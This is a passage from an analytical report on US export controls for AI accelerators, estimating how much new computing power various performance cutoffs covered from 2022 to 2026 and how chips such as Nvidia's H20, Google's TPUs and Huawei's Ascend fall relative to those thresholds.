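| Lighter controls | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Exporters could send chips under the lighter controls to China without an ordinary licence if they first notified the government and officials raised no objection. The Bureau of Industry and Security described these chips as "just below the restricted threshold" and said the density measure was meant to prevent future workarounds. The revision also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries, because the bureau feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

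The density measure makes it harder to avoid the rule by dividing a large chip into smaller ones. An H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of 19.4. Suppose a maker sold it as four separate chips, each with a quarter of the silicon and a TPP of 3,958. All four would have been exempt in 2022, but they would need a licence under the revised rule because each would still have a density of 19.4. To get below the 1,600 TPP line, the maker would have to divide the H100 into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,583, and ten small chips are much harder to combine into one fast system than four.

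Density makes coverage harder to calculate, because sales estimates don't include silicon area. For the two groups together, a cutoff of 2,400 TPP is a good approximation. A chip with that TPP would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to fall below the lowest density threshold of 1.6, and chip factories can't print a single piece larger than about 860. Among the chips with sales estimates for 2023 and 2024, only Nvidia's H20 and a small number of early TPUs have a TPP below 2,400.

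### Coverage from 2022 to 2024

The table shows the share of each year's tracked compute in chips at or above a given cutoff. The last column names the chips that drop out between one row and the next. The percentages are calculated from quarterly estimates that Epoch AI produced in January 2026. For 2024, they use the later figure of about 300,000 Trainium2 chips from Epoch AI's methodology instead of the original 500,000.

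| Cutoff (TPP) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Chips that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | over 99% | 97% | TPU v4i, H20 |
| 4,800 | 95% | 86% | 88% | Trainium1, Inferentia, TPU v5e, TPU v4 |
| 5,000 | 14% | 79% | 88% | A100, A800 |
| 10,000 | 14% | 78% | 80% | Ascend 910B, MI250X, TPU v5p |
| 15,800 | 14% | 78% | 70% | Trainium2, Ascend 910C, TPU v6e, MI300A |
| 16,000 | 0% | 0% | 18% | H100, H200, H800 |
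| 21,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% | MI300X |

The MI chips are AMD's Instinct accelerators. All of the computing power still covered at 21,000 TPP in 2024 came from the first B200s, which Nvidia shipped at the end of the year. The percentages are shares of a total that grew from about 280,000 H100-equivalents in 2022 to 1.3 million in 2023 and 5.2 million in 2024.

The usual conversion from H100-equivalents to TPP gives too low a figure for the MI250X and the TPU v4. The MI250X does 383 trillion operations a second at both 8 and 16 bits. Its 8-bit speed is only 0.19 of an H100's, which implies a TPP of about 3,100, but the export rules use the highest value, which is about 6,100, at 16 bits. Similarly, the TPU v4 has a TPP of 4,400, although its 8-bit speed implies 2,200. The table uses the higher TPP to place each chip on its step. This choice barely affects coverage at 4,800, since the MI250X provided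 less than 0.2% of computing power in 2024 and the TPU v4 is below the cutoff either way.

The H100 dominated the market in 2023, as the A100 had in 2022. Together with the H800, its version for China, it accounted for 78% of the year's computing power. The largest step in the distribution therefore moved from just below 5,000 TPP to just above 15,800. Raising a rule's cutoff from 15,800 to 16,000 would have reduced its coverage from more than three-quarters of the computing power sold in 2023 to none.

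Measured coverage at the H100's level (15,800 TPP) fell from 78% in 2023 to 70% in 2024 because Epoch AI's estimates for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, and most of those companies' chips were slower than an H100. For Nvidia and Google alone, coverage at that level was 78% in both years, and coverage at 4,800 TPP rose from 86% to 89%.

An H100-level cutoff is also sensitive to small differences in specifications. AMD's MI300A, built mainly for scientific supercomputers, is 1% slower than an H100. AMD shipped about 110,000 of them in 2024, and a cutoff 1% lower would have raised coverage from 70% to 72%.

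### The 2022 cliff

In 2022, raising the cutoff by about 4%, from 4,800 to 5,000 TPP, would have reduced coverage from 95% to 14%. It would have exempted the A100 and its Chinese version, the A800, which together provided 81% of the year's computing power. Only the first 39,000 or so H100s would have remained above the cutoff. Someone writing a rule that year might have seen 5,000 as a natural round number.

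The drop in coverage shrank quickly as the H100 replaced the A100. The same move would have reduced coverage by seven percentage points in 2023 and not at all in 2024, when the estimates no longer include any A100 sales. The A100, which the export rule matched so closely, was already being replaced when the rule came into force. Together with the A800, it made up 92% of Nvidia's computing power in the third quarter of 2022, 58% in the fourth quarter and 30% in the first quarter of 2023.

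The A100 remained important for longer in the installed base than in new sales. A100s and A800s made up about 20% of all tracked compute shipped from the start of 2022 to the end of 2023. By the end of 2024, their cumulative share had fallen to about 5%. These figures leave out A100s sold in 2020 and 2021, which would raise both shares. The choice between a threshold of 4,800 and one of 5,000 would therefore have mattered for a rule on the use of existing chips for at least a year after it stopped mattering for a rule on new sales.

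Lowering the cutoff slightly would also have changed which chips it covered. Google's TPU v4 is 400 points below the cutoff, so a cutoff of 4,400 would have included it. This would have made little difference to an export rule, because Google uses TPUs mainly in its own data centres. It would have mattered more under a rule that applied to every chip in use anywhere.

### Missing makers and months

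The 95% figure for 2022 is probably too high. The TPU estimates begin only on 31 October of that year, and all the TPUs they cover were below 4,800 TPP. In those two months, Google received TPUs equivalent to about 14,000 H100s. At that rate, the full-year total would have been about 83,000. The Nvidia figures leave out only January 2022. Filling both gaps at the nearest available rate lowers coverage to about 78% at 4,800 TPP and about 10% at 5,000 TPP.

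TPU purchases may have been lower earlier in 2022, so 78% is a rough estimate and not a minimum. But fourth-quarter data support the lower end of the range. Coverage at 4,800 TPP that quarter was 85% based on recorded sales, or about 79% if October's TPUs are added at the November and December rate. Coverage may therefore have risen after 2022, although the unadjusted table shows it falling from 95% to 86%.

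The 2023 data omits chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI doesn't correct for this because, it says, these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024 and probably less before that. But in its own table, their chips provided about 18% of computing power in the first quarter of 2024, even excluding Trainium2, which Amazon didn't launch until late that year.

If the missing makers supplied 10% of all computing power in 2023, coverage was 77% with all of their chips below 4,800 TPP and 87% with all of them above it. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because Amazon's older chips were below the cutoff, AMD's MI250X was above it, and Huawei's Ascend 910B had versions on both sides.

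The 2024 estimates include all of these makers, so the remaining uncertainty is about individual chips. Counting every 910B as below 4,800 TPP would reduce coverage at that threshold from 88% to 85%. The table uses the top of Epoch AI's range for the number of older Amazon chips, 1 million. Using the bottom of the range, 200,000, would raise coverage to 91%.

### Many chips, little computing power

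Chips below 4,800 TPP made up 41% of the accelerators shipped in 2024, but only 12% of the computing power:

| 2024 shipments | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 1,450,000 | 288,000 | 18% | 6% |
| Trainium1 and Inferentia | 1,000,000 | 192,000 | 12% | 4% |
| H20 | 963,000 | 144,000 | 12% | 3% |
| All below 4,800 TPP | 3,413,000 | 624,000 | 41% | 12% |
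| All at or above 4,800 TPP | 4,839,000 | 4,550,000 | 59% | 88% |

The average chip below the line had 18% of an H100's computing power, compared with 94% for the average chip above it. The split was much the same in 2023, with 43% of chips and 14% of computing power below the line. If Amazon shipped only 200,000 older chips in 2024, the 2024 shares below the line fall to 35% and 9%.

Extending the rule to the last 12% would have brought 3.4 million more chips under it, an increase of about 70%. About 2.5 million of these would have been easy to find because they were Google's and Amazon's own chips, so a requirement to register them would have involved only two companies.

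The three chip families in the table are below the cutoff for different reasons. The v5e is small and cheap by design, and Amazon's older chips were a generation behind. Neither has any obvious connection with the export rules. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with those rules, but it accounts for only a little under a quarter of the computing power below the cutoff in 2024. Treating all of that computing power as a response to regulation would greatly overstate how much of it was.

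### The A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by making versions of its chips with slower connections. The A800 is an A100 with NVLink limited to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 is an H100 with the same limit, down from 900. Both kept the full TPP of the original chips, but the rule restricted only chips that met both its TPP and connection-speed conditions, so Nvidia could legally sell them in China without a licence.

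Nvidia could have exempted the A100 by making it about 4% slower at calculation and leaving its connections untouched, but the same approach would have made the H100 70% slower. Limiting the connections instead worked for both generations and did not reduce their TPP.

| | A800 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on | A100 | H100 | H100 |
| On sale | October 2022 to October 2023 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | February 2024 to April 2025 |
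| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| NVLink, gigabytes a second | 400 | 400 | 900 |
| Chips sold by end of 2024 | 121,000 | 116,000 | 963,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 38,000 | 116,000 | 144,000 |

Epoch AI's central estimates of units sold, shown in the table, imply that in 2023, the first full year of the export controls, Nvidia sold Chinese customers about 116,000 chips with a TPP more than three times the cutoff. The coverage figures above include these chips because their TPP is above 4,800, but the rule in force at the time did not cover them. Excluding the A800 and H800 reduces coverage for 2023 from 86% to about 74%. The difference had grown to 17 percentage points in the third quarter, the last before the rule changed.

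The revised rule dropped the bandwidth condition, so slower connections no longer exempted a chip, and Nvidia had to cut calculation speed instead. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's TPP, but Nvidia restored its connections to the full 900 gigabytes a second, which the new rule did not limit.

The H20 falls just below the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is about 1% below the threshold of 2,400. Its density, calculated using the H100's area of 814 square millimetres, is 2.9, just under the 3.2 that would have triggered the lighter controls. It therefore avoided even the requirement to notify the government. The large chip area helps keep density low, because disabling part of a chip reduces its TPP but not the area counted.

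In 2024, Nvidia sold about four times as many H20s as it had ever sold A800s and H800s combined, but those H20s provided slightly less total computing power, 144,000 H100-equivalents compared with 155,000. Nvidia's total sales were also growing fast, so China's share of the computing power it sold, counting only the versions made for China, fell from 13% in 2023 to 4% in 2024.

Chinese customers also paid more per unit of peak computing power. An H20 cost roughly $12,000 and had 15% of an H100's peak computing power, which works out to about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. Other buyers paid about $28,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. One reason Chinese customers accepted the price is that the H20 has much stronger memory than its TPP suggests.

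AMD designed the MI308X, a reduced version of its MI300X, for China. According to Epoch AI, it is unclear whether AMD shipped the chip in large numbers before the US government blocked it, along with the H20, in April 2025.

### Past sales as a guide to future coverage

Coverage calculated from past sales can overstate a rule's effect, because chipmakers and buyers adapt to the rule. H20 sales give a rough idea of the size of the overstatement. Chinese customers spent about $11.6 billion on H20s in 2024, which would have bought about 385,000 H800s at $30,000 each. If the revised rule had stopped sales of covered chips and nothing had replaced them, Chinese customers would have lost all of that computing power. Instead, they bought H20s equivalent to 144,000 H100s, so the rule reduced the computing power they bought by about 63%.

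The comparison assumes that buyers would have spent as much on H800s as they did on H20s. They might have spent more, because H800s are faster, and the rule would then have had a larger effect. The effect would have been smaller if some buyers bought extra H20s to make up for the lower speed and would have spent less on H800s.

The 2022 rule did much less to reduce peak computing power, because customers who switched from the A100 to the A800, or from the H100 to the H800, lost none of it. Any benefit to the United States had to come from the replacements' slower chip-to-chip connections, which make it harder to use many chips together. Within a year, the bureau decided that this benefit was not enough to justify keeping the connection-speed test.

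The share of the world's new chips that an export rule covers is a poor guide to the rule's effect. In 2023 the A800 and H800 accounted for only 11% of tracked compute, so the 2022 rule still covered about three-quarters of new chips worldwide. But the rule applied to sales to China, where Nvidia could sell these special versions without a licence. Covered chips' share of Nvidia's legal sales there must have been close to zero.

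A better forecast would be based on how much customers in the restricted market are likely to spend and which chip a maker could design to fall just below every threshold in the rule. Dividing the spending by the chip's price and multiplying by its performance gives an estimate of the computing power that would remain available. For the 2023 rule, the result would have depended mainly on the 2,400 TPP threshold and the density threshold of 3.2. The better-known threshold of 4,800 had little bearing on the design of the H20.

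Such a forecast can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI dates the first A800 shipments to October 2022, the month the original rule came out, and the first H20 shipments to February 2024, four months after the revision. Both times, Nvidia was selling a replacement chip before anyone could have collected a full year of sales data under the new rule.

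## 2025 and 2026: Blackwell chips and custom accelerators

In 2025 a cutoff of 4,800 TPP covered about 99% of new computing power, up from 88% in 2024, because most of the chips below that line had left the market. Coverage now depended more on how far above 4,800 TPP the cutoff was set. A cutoff at the H100's level covered about 71%, and one at 21,000 TPP about 62%. Google's TPU v6e accounted for most of the computing power that the H100-level cutoff missed. Google replaced it during 2026 with chips more than twice as fast, and coverage at 21,000 TPP probably rose to around 90%.

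### Filling in the end of 2025

Epoch AI's January 2026 table only partly covers the last quarter of 2025. Its Nvidia estimates end on 26 October and its Google estimates on 2 November, and it has no fourth-quarter figures for AMD, while its Huawei and Amazon figures run to the end of December. The unadjusted table therefore gives too much weight to Huawei's and Amazon's chips, which are slower than an H100, and too little to Blackwell.

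The full-year figures below assume that Nvidia and Google kept shipping at their October rates until the end of December, which multiplies Nvidia's fourth-quarter entries by about 3.5 (92 days ÷ 26) and Google's by about 2.8 (92 ÷ 33). AMD's fourth-quarter figures repeat those from its third quarter. The full-year figures also use Epoch AI's later figure of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for the year and include about 110,000 Cambricon chips.

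These steps give 13.2 million H100-equivalents for 2025, of which 2.6 million come from filling the gap. Adding the 6.8 million from 2022 to 2024 brings the total to 20 million, which matches the rounded cumulative figure in Epoch AI's methodology. The match is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check because both totals are based largely on the same estimates.

Nvidia's sales were growing, so assuming a constant rate probably understates them. If Nvidia shipped 20% more than assumed after 26 October, coverage at 21,000 TPP would be about one percentage point higher.

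### Coverage in 2025

| Cutoff (TPP) | 2024 | 2025, recorded sales only | 2025, full year | Chips that drop out at this step in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 97% | 99% | 99% | H20 |
| 4,800 | 88% | 99% | 99% | TPU v5e, Siyuan 590 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 98% | 98% | Ascend 910B, TPU v5p |
| 14,000 | 76% | 86% | 89% | Trainium2, Ascend 910C |
| 15,800 | 70% | 68% | 71% | TPU v6e, MI300A |
| 16,000 | 18% | 62% | 66% | H100, H200 |
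| 21,000 | 10% | 59% | 62% | MI300X, MI325X |
| 38,000 | 10% | 56% | 59% | TPU v7, MI350X |

The percentages are again calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, using 8-bit rates. Counting 4-bit arithmetic would raise the B300's TPP but would not move any chip across the cutoffs listed.

Chips below 4,800 TPP provided about 624,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and only 127,000 in 2025. Google received its last v5e chips early in 2025, and the United States blocked the H20 in April. Epoch AI's estimates include no older Amazon chips for 2025. Amazon may have received some, but even 200,000 would have made up only 0.3% of the year's computing power.

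The number of exempt chips fell too. About 740,000 (8%) of the 9.6 million accelerators shipped in 2025 were below 4,800 TPP, compared with 41% in 2024. Licensing or registering every accelerator would have been much less burdensome than a year earlier.

There was also very little computing power just above the cutoff. Doubling the cutoff to 10,000 TPP would have reduced coverage by one percentage point, mostly by exempting Huawei's 910B and Google's v5p. In 2022, by comparison, raising it by 4% would have exempted most of the market.

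### The Blackwell step

Nvidia's B200 and B300 supplied 58% of the computing power shipped in 2025. Epoch AI rates both at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, or 40,000 TPP, so they form a single step on that year's curve, by far the largest. By this measure, the B300 is mainly a memory upgrade. By the third quarter, the B300 provided more than half of the computing power Nvidia sold.

Blackwell's rise shows up clearly in the quarterly figures for a cutoff of 21,000 TPP:

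| 2025 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 21,000 TPP | 51% | 57% | 67% | 70% |

The annual figure of 62% was therefore out of date by December. A rule with the same cutoff that took effect in January 2026 would have started from about 70%.

Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks are rated 10% faster than standalone versions, according to Epoch AI, which uses the rack figure for both. A standalone B200 is therefore closer to 36,000 TPP. A cutoff of 38,000 would cover the rack version but not the standalone one, although the two are nearly the same product. A cutoff of 21,000 would cover both.

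That makes the range from 21,000 to about 35,000 TPP a fairly safe place for a cutoff, because small errors in specifications wouldn't change the result. The only known exception is the weaker B100. Epoch AI counts its sales with the B200's and thinks they were low.

Blackwell sales may also have been higher than Epoch estimates. Nvidia's own count through October 2025 was about 460,000 chips above Epoch's. If all of those chips were sold in 2025, coverage at 21,000 TPP would be about 65% instead of 62%, and coverage at the H100's level would be about 74% instead of 71%.

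### The TPU v6e, just below the H100

The second-largest step in 2025, at 14,700 TPP, came from Google's v6e chips, each about 7% slower than an H100. Google received about 2.5 million of them that year, which provided 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 18% of the world total.

A rule meant to cover "H100-class chips and above" might have used the H100's own TPP of 15,832 as the cutoff. Lowering that cutoff by a tenth, to about 14,250, would have raised coverage from 71% to 89% and the number of chips covered from 4.4 million to 6.9 million. In 2024 the same change would have raised coverage by only six percentage points, because Google had just begun to receive the v6e.

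The v6e performs just below the H100, the industry's most common reference point. This appears to be a coincidence, since Epoch AI describes the v6e as a cost-optimised chip and nothing suggests that Google designed it with a regulatory threshold in mind. But a regulator who used the H100 as a benchmark without checking sales would have accidentally exempted almost a fifth of new computing power.

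The size of this step is less certain than the Blackwell step's. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 563,000 to 921,000 v6e chips. If estimates for the whole year were wrong by the same proportion, the step would be between about 14 and 21 points.

As with the TPU v4, the exemption would have mattered little for an export rule. But a requirement to register large holdings of AI chips or report how they are used would have missed most of Google's computing power from that year.

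### Trainium, Ascend and Instinct chips

Amazon's Trainium2 and Huawei's Ascend 910C lie between 10,000 and 14,000 TPP and account for the nine-point drop between those cutoffs, with the Trainium2 contributing 5.6 points and the 910C 3.5. US licensing has little direct effect on either chip because Amazon keeps its chips and Huawei sells the Ascend in China.

AMD's chips fall on both sides of 21,000 TPP. The MI300X and MI325X have a TPP of about 20,920, less than half a percent below the line, and supplied 3% of computing power in 2025. The newer MI350X and MI355X have about 37,000 and 40,000. In the third quarter of 2025, the newer pair already provided 57% of AMD's computing power, partly because customers had shown little interest in the MI325X.

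Amazon's Trainium3 also falls short of 21,000 TPP, by 4%. According to Amazon's specifications, it performs 2,520 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,200. That is 27% faster than an H100. The sales estimates exclude it, but Epoch AI cites a February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 that year. Including that many would raise 2025 coverage at the H100's level by about half a percentage point and lower coverage at 21,000 TPP by about one point. The forecast was for production, so most of those chips would not have reached data centres until 2026.

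### Faster TPUs in 2026

Epoch's You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, only slightly more than a year earlier, but with two and a half times the combined computing power.

| Google TPUs | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 781,000 | about 485,000 | about 800,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.8 million | about 1 million | about 2 million |
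| H100-equivalents per chip | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The second-quarter figures follow from You's growth rates. Google's chips would average 2.1 H100-equivalents if about four-fifths were v7, at 2.3 each, and one-fifth were v6e.

The TPU 8i is the most likely reason the third-quarter average was above the v7's rating. Millward quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as calling the 8i's performance comparable to that of Nvidia's Rubin. Tan gave no peak rate, and the 8i is designed to run trained models, a task in which memory and networking can matter more than arithmetic. His comparison therefore doesn't establish the 8i's TPP. If the 8i did raise the average, its TPP must be higher than the v7's.

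Chips just below the H100 in performance have almost disappeared from new sales. In the third quarter of 2025, v6e chips made up 18% of the world's new computing power. If one in ten of the TPUs shipped a year later were still a v6e, those 80,000 chips would provide about 74,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 1% of the quarter's likely total. Lowering an H100-level cutoff by a tenth would therefore capture very little more of the new computing power.

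The step remains for a rule that applies to chips already in use. At the end of 2025, the v6e made up about 13% of all tracked compute shipped since 2022. If growth continued at its recent pace, that share would fall to about 5% by the end of 2026.

Forecasts of TPU numbers for 2026 look too high. TrendForce predicted that Google's shipments would grow by more than 40%, which would bring them to about 4 million chips if Epoch AI's count for 2025 is the baseline. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* also reports forecasts of about 4 million, up from 2 million. Epoch AI's separate estimates for the first three quarters add up to about 1.7 million. The remaining 2.3 million would have to ship in the last quarter and would cost about $27 billion at $12,000 each. Yet Broadcom forecast only $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue from all customers for its next quarter, according to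 Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

A count based on Broadcom's accounts may miss some TPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, has become a second design partner for the newest generation. The shortfall in numbers affects coverage less than it might seem, because the 1.7 million TPUs shipped by September provided nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, compared with 2.7 million from all the TPUs of 2025.

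Google has also begun to sell TPUs to other companies. SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's demand at 1 million chips or more, and Broadcom's Tan said in September 2026 that deliveries to Anthropic were growing. A rule that applies when a chip changes owners can now cover some TPUs, which it could not do when Google kept them all.

### Coverage in 2026

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, Epoch) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch) puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Growth of 2.5-fold from 2025 would bring 2026 shipments to about 33 million H100-equivalents.

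It's easier to estimate the computing power below 21,000 TPP than the much larger amount above it, since only a few product lines remain there:

| Chips below 21,000 TPP | 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 2026, rough range | Assumption for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e and older | 2.4 | about 0.25 | Phase-out implied by the average speed of new TPUs |
| Trainium2 and Trainium3 | 0.7 | about 1.9 | Amazon grows as fast as the market |
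| Huawei and Cambricon | 0.6 | 0.6–1.1 | Reported production targets |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H20 | 0.8 | 0–1.0 | From no sales to late-2025 sales plus 700,000 stockpiled H200s |
| AMD MI300X, MI325X and MI300A | 0.4 | 0–0.35 | Between no sales and the late-2025 rate |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.7–4.5 | |
| Share of all computing power | 38% | 8–14% | |

On these assumptions, coverage at 21,000 TPP would rise from 62% in 2025 to between 86% and 92% in 2026. Coverage at the H100's level would be between 90% and 97%, depending mostly on how quickly Amazon moved from the Trainium2 to the Trainium3. Coverage at 4,800 TPP would be above 99%, so a lower cutoff would add less than one percentage point.

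Amazon's shipments are the largest unknown. If they grew fivefold instead of 2.5-fold while the world total stayed the same, coverage at 21,000 TPP would drop to between 81% and 86%. Most of the Trainium3's computing power would then be just below that threshold, as the v6e was just below the H100 in 2025.

Rubin does not affect any of these cutoffs. It is faster than Blackwell, so replacing a Blackwell chip with a Rubin chip moves computing power from one covered tier to a higher one. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin revenue by July, according to Epoch AI, so Blackwell was still at the top of the market for most of 2026, joined by the newer TPUs and AMD's MI350 series.

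### Chinese accelerators

All the Chinese chips with sales estimates are slower than an H100, and together they supplied about 4% of new computing power in 2025.

| | TPP | Chips shipped in 2025 | Share of world computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 4,100–5,500 | 110,000 | 0.2% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 4,480–6,400 | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 600,000 | 3.5% |

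Epoch AI notes that Bernstein's ratings put the 590 below 4,800 TPP, at 4,493, and the 910B above it, at 5,120. A cutoff of 10,000 TPP would cover the 910C, but one of 14,000 would exempt it. A cutoff of 15,800, the H100's level, would cover no Chinese chip in the table, so an international agreement that used it would have exempted China's entire domestic output in 2025.

Targets for 2026 suggest more chips but not much more speed per chip. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double production of the 910C. Doubling Bloomberg's 2025 figure of about 300,000 gives 600,000 chips, or 460,000 H100-equivalents, while doubling Epoch's figure of 600,000 gives 1.2 million chips, or about 920,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents if they all performed like the 590. The 590's faster successor, the Siyuan 690, was not due to enter mass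 production until the second half of the year, and some of the 500,000 may be weaker chips.

Huawei announced in 2025 that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 8,000, well below the 910C's. One reason the newer chip can have a lower figure is that Huawei built the 910C by joining two processors in one package. A shift from the 910C to the 950 would move Huawei's computing power below a cutoff of 10,000 TPP but leave it above 4,800.

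Together, these targets amount to 0.6–1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2% to 3% of the projected world total. Chinese chip makers could meet them and still lose share because other chip makers' output is growing faster.

China has more computing power than its own chips provide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs and production data, that about 10% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Chinese-made chips and the versions Nvidia designed for China account for 5% to 6% of tracked compute through 2025. The gap of a few percentage points could come from other imports, legal or not, from sales in 2026, or from differences between the two methods.

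Huawei can build large sites despite the low performance of each chip, but its sites are still smaller than the largest elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that one of its biggest, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

### The January 2026 export limits

The US rule of January 2026 kept the 4,800 TPP licence requirement. A chip bound for China qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of refusal. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the debate over the rule, is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

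Among chips already on the market, the bandwidth limit excludes none that the performance limit allows, since every chip in the 2025 estimates with a TPP below 21,000 also meets the bandwidth limit. Of these, the MI325X comes closest to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,920 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

| TPP | 2025 shipments (million H100-equivalents) | Share of computing power |
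|---|---|---|
| Below 4,800 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 4,800 to 21,000 | 4.9 | 37% |
| 21,000 and above | 8.2 | 62% |

Measured by 2025 shipments, the share of computing power subject to a presumption of refusal fell from 99% to 62%. That drop overstates how much computing power the rule made available to Chinese buyers, because much of the middle band came from chips that are not widely sold to outside customers or were already Chinese. Google's TPUs supplied about half of the band's computing power, Amazon's Trainium2 another 15% and Huawei's own chips 11%. The remaining quarter came from Nvidia and AMD, the two US companies in the estimates that sell accelerators widely to outside customers. That quarter amounted to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total.

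By 2026 the middle band had shrunk to between 8% and 14% of new computing power, as customers moved to Blackwell and Google moved to faster TPUs. The rule therefore matters less worldwide each quarter, but it could matter a great deal for China. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Together they have nearly five times the computing power of all the H20s it sold in 2024, and more than all the Chinese-made accelerators of 2025 combined.

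Other conditions limit how many of those chips can reach China. The rule caps a product's sales there at half the volume sold to US customers, and exporters must show that the sales won't cause shortages for US buyers. Even after US approval, the Chinese government can discourage its companies from buying. The coverage figures are an upper bound on what the rule allows and don't predict sales.

The new limits also change which chip a maker would design for China. Under the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20, which has 15% of an H100's peak rate. Nvidia builds each B200 from two pieces of silicon, and a chip with only one of them would have a TPP of 18,000 to 20,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second. That chip would be under both limits and seven or eight times as fast as an H20, though Nvidia would still need a licence for every sale.

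The November 2026 rule on renting out computing power abroad left the per-chip cutoffs unchanged, so it covers chips in the 4,800 to 21,000 TPP band as well as Blackwell. A Chinese company could therefore face case-by-case review when buying H200s and need a separate licence to rent a large cluster of them abroad.

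## Whether the distribution keeps its shape across chip generations

Anyone choosing a cutoff for a future year has to rely on past sales, so it matters which features of the distribution persist across chip generations. For most of the time since 2018, a single generation has accounted for more than half of Nvidia's installed computing power. The coverage of a fixed cutoff has been much less stable and has usually risen. The share of new computing power from chips that perform close to the flagship fell when Blackwell arrived but recovered within a year.

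### The largest generation

Epoch AI has estimated each generation's share of the computing power of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips for every quarter up to the end of 2024. The oldest generations in the table, Pascal and Volta, came before Ampere, the generation of the A100. The rows for 2025 are calculated from the sales estimates, plus about 300,000 H100-equivalents for chips sold before 2022.

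| Quarter | Largest share | Second-largest share |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2020 | Volta, 96% | Pascal, 3% |
| Second quarter 2021 | Volta, 50% | Ampere, 49% |
| Fourth quarter 2022 | Ampere, 87% | Volta, 12% |
| First quarter 2024 | Hopper, 49% | Ampere, 47% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | Hopper, 77% | Ampere, 21% |
| Second quarter 2025 | Hopper, 52% | Blackwell, 40% |
| Third quarter 2025 | Blackwell, 52% | Hopper, 42% |
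| Fourth quarter 2025 | Blackwell, 62% | Hopper, 33% |

Chip generations hold nearly equal shares only briefly. Hopper's share of Nvidia's installed base was 33% at the end of 2023, 49% a quarter later and 59% the quarter after that. The share above a cutoff between the A100 and the H100 would have grown by 10 to 16 percentage points each quarter without any change to the rule.

The figures up to 2024 depend on a fairly small sample. Epoch divided Nvidia's revenue among generations based on the chips in its database of AI clusters, which covers more than 500 systems according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Those systems account for about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and Epoch assumed that the other 80% had the same mix. It also assumed that chips start work three months after sale and last five years on average.

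Worldwide computing power is less concentrated in a single chip generation when chips from Nvidia's rivals are included. Hopper chips made up 57% of all tracked compute shipped from 2022 to the end of 2024. By the end of 2025, Blackwell was the largest generation, but it made up only 42% of the total shipped since 2022, even though it supplied about 60% of the computing power sold in 2025.

The 2025 figures use newer data for the fourth quarter because the January table was incomplete for those months. Epoch AI has since published spending on each major chip through December 2025, as part of a study of price and performance. Dividing the spending on Nvidia chips by Epoch's prices and applying the usual 8-bit ratings gives 2.96 million H100-equivalents for that quarter. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists the same number, probably from the same database.

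That is 16% more than Nvidia would have shipped at its October rate, which the earlier full-year figures assumed would continue. The new data also imply only about 23,000 H100s and H200s for the quarter, roughly what Epoch had already recorded for October alone. With these changes, world shipments for 2025 rise from 13.2 million to 13.6 million H100-equivalents, and coverage at 21,000 TPP rises from 62% to about 66%. The calculations below use the newer figures.

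### How quickly a generation loses its majority

Because shipments grow so fast, a new generation can overtake everything sold before it in less than a year. Suppose that shipments grow by a factor of *g* each year and that a new generation takes a constant share *s* of them. After *t* years, its share of all computing power ever shipped is:

Share of the total = *s* × (1 − *g*^−*t*)

The new generation reaches half of the total when:

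*t* = −ln(1 − 1 ÷ 2*s*) ÷ ln *g*

You puts recent growth at about 2.5-fold a year. The table also shows the result for slower growth of 1.5-fold.

| New generation's share of shipments | Time to reach half, 2.5-fold growth | Time to reach half, 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 months | 21 months |
| 80% | 13 months | 29 months |
| 60% | 23 months | 53 months |
| 50% or less | Never | Never |

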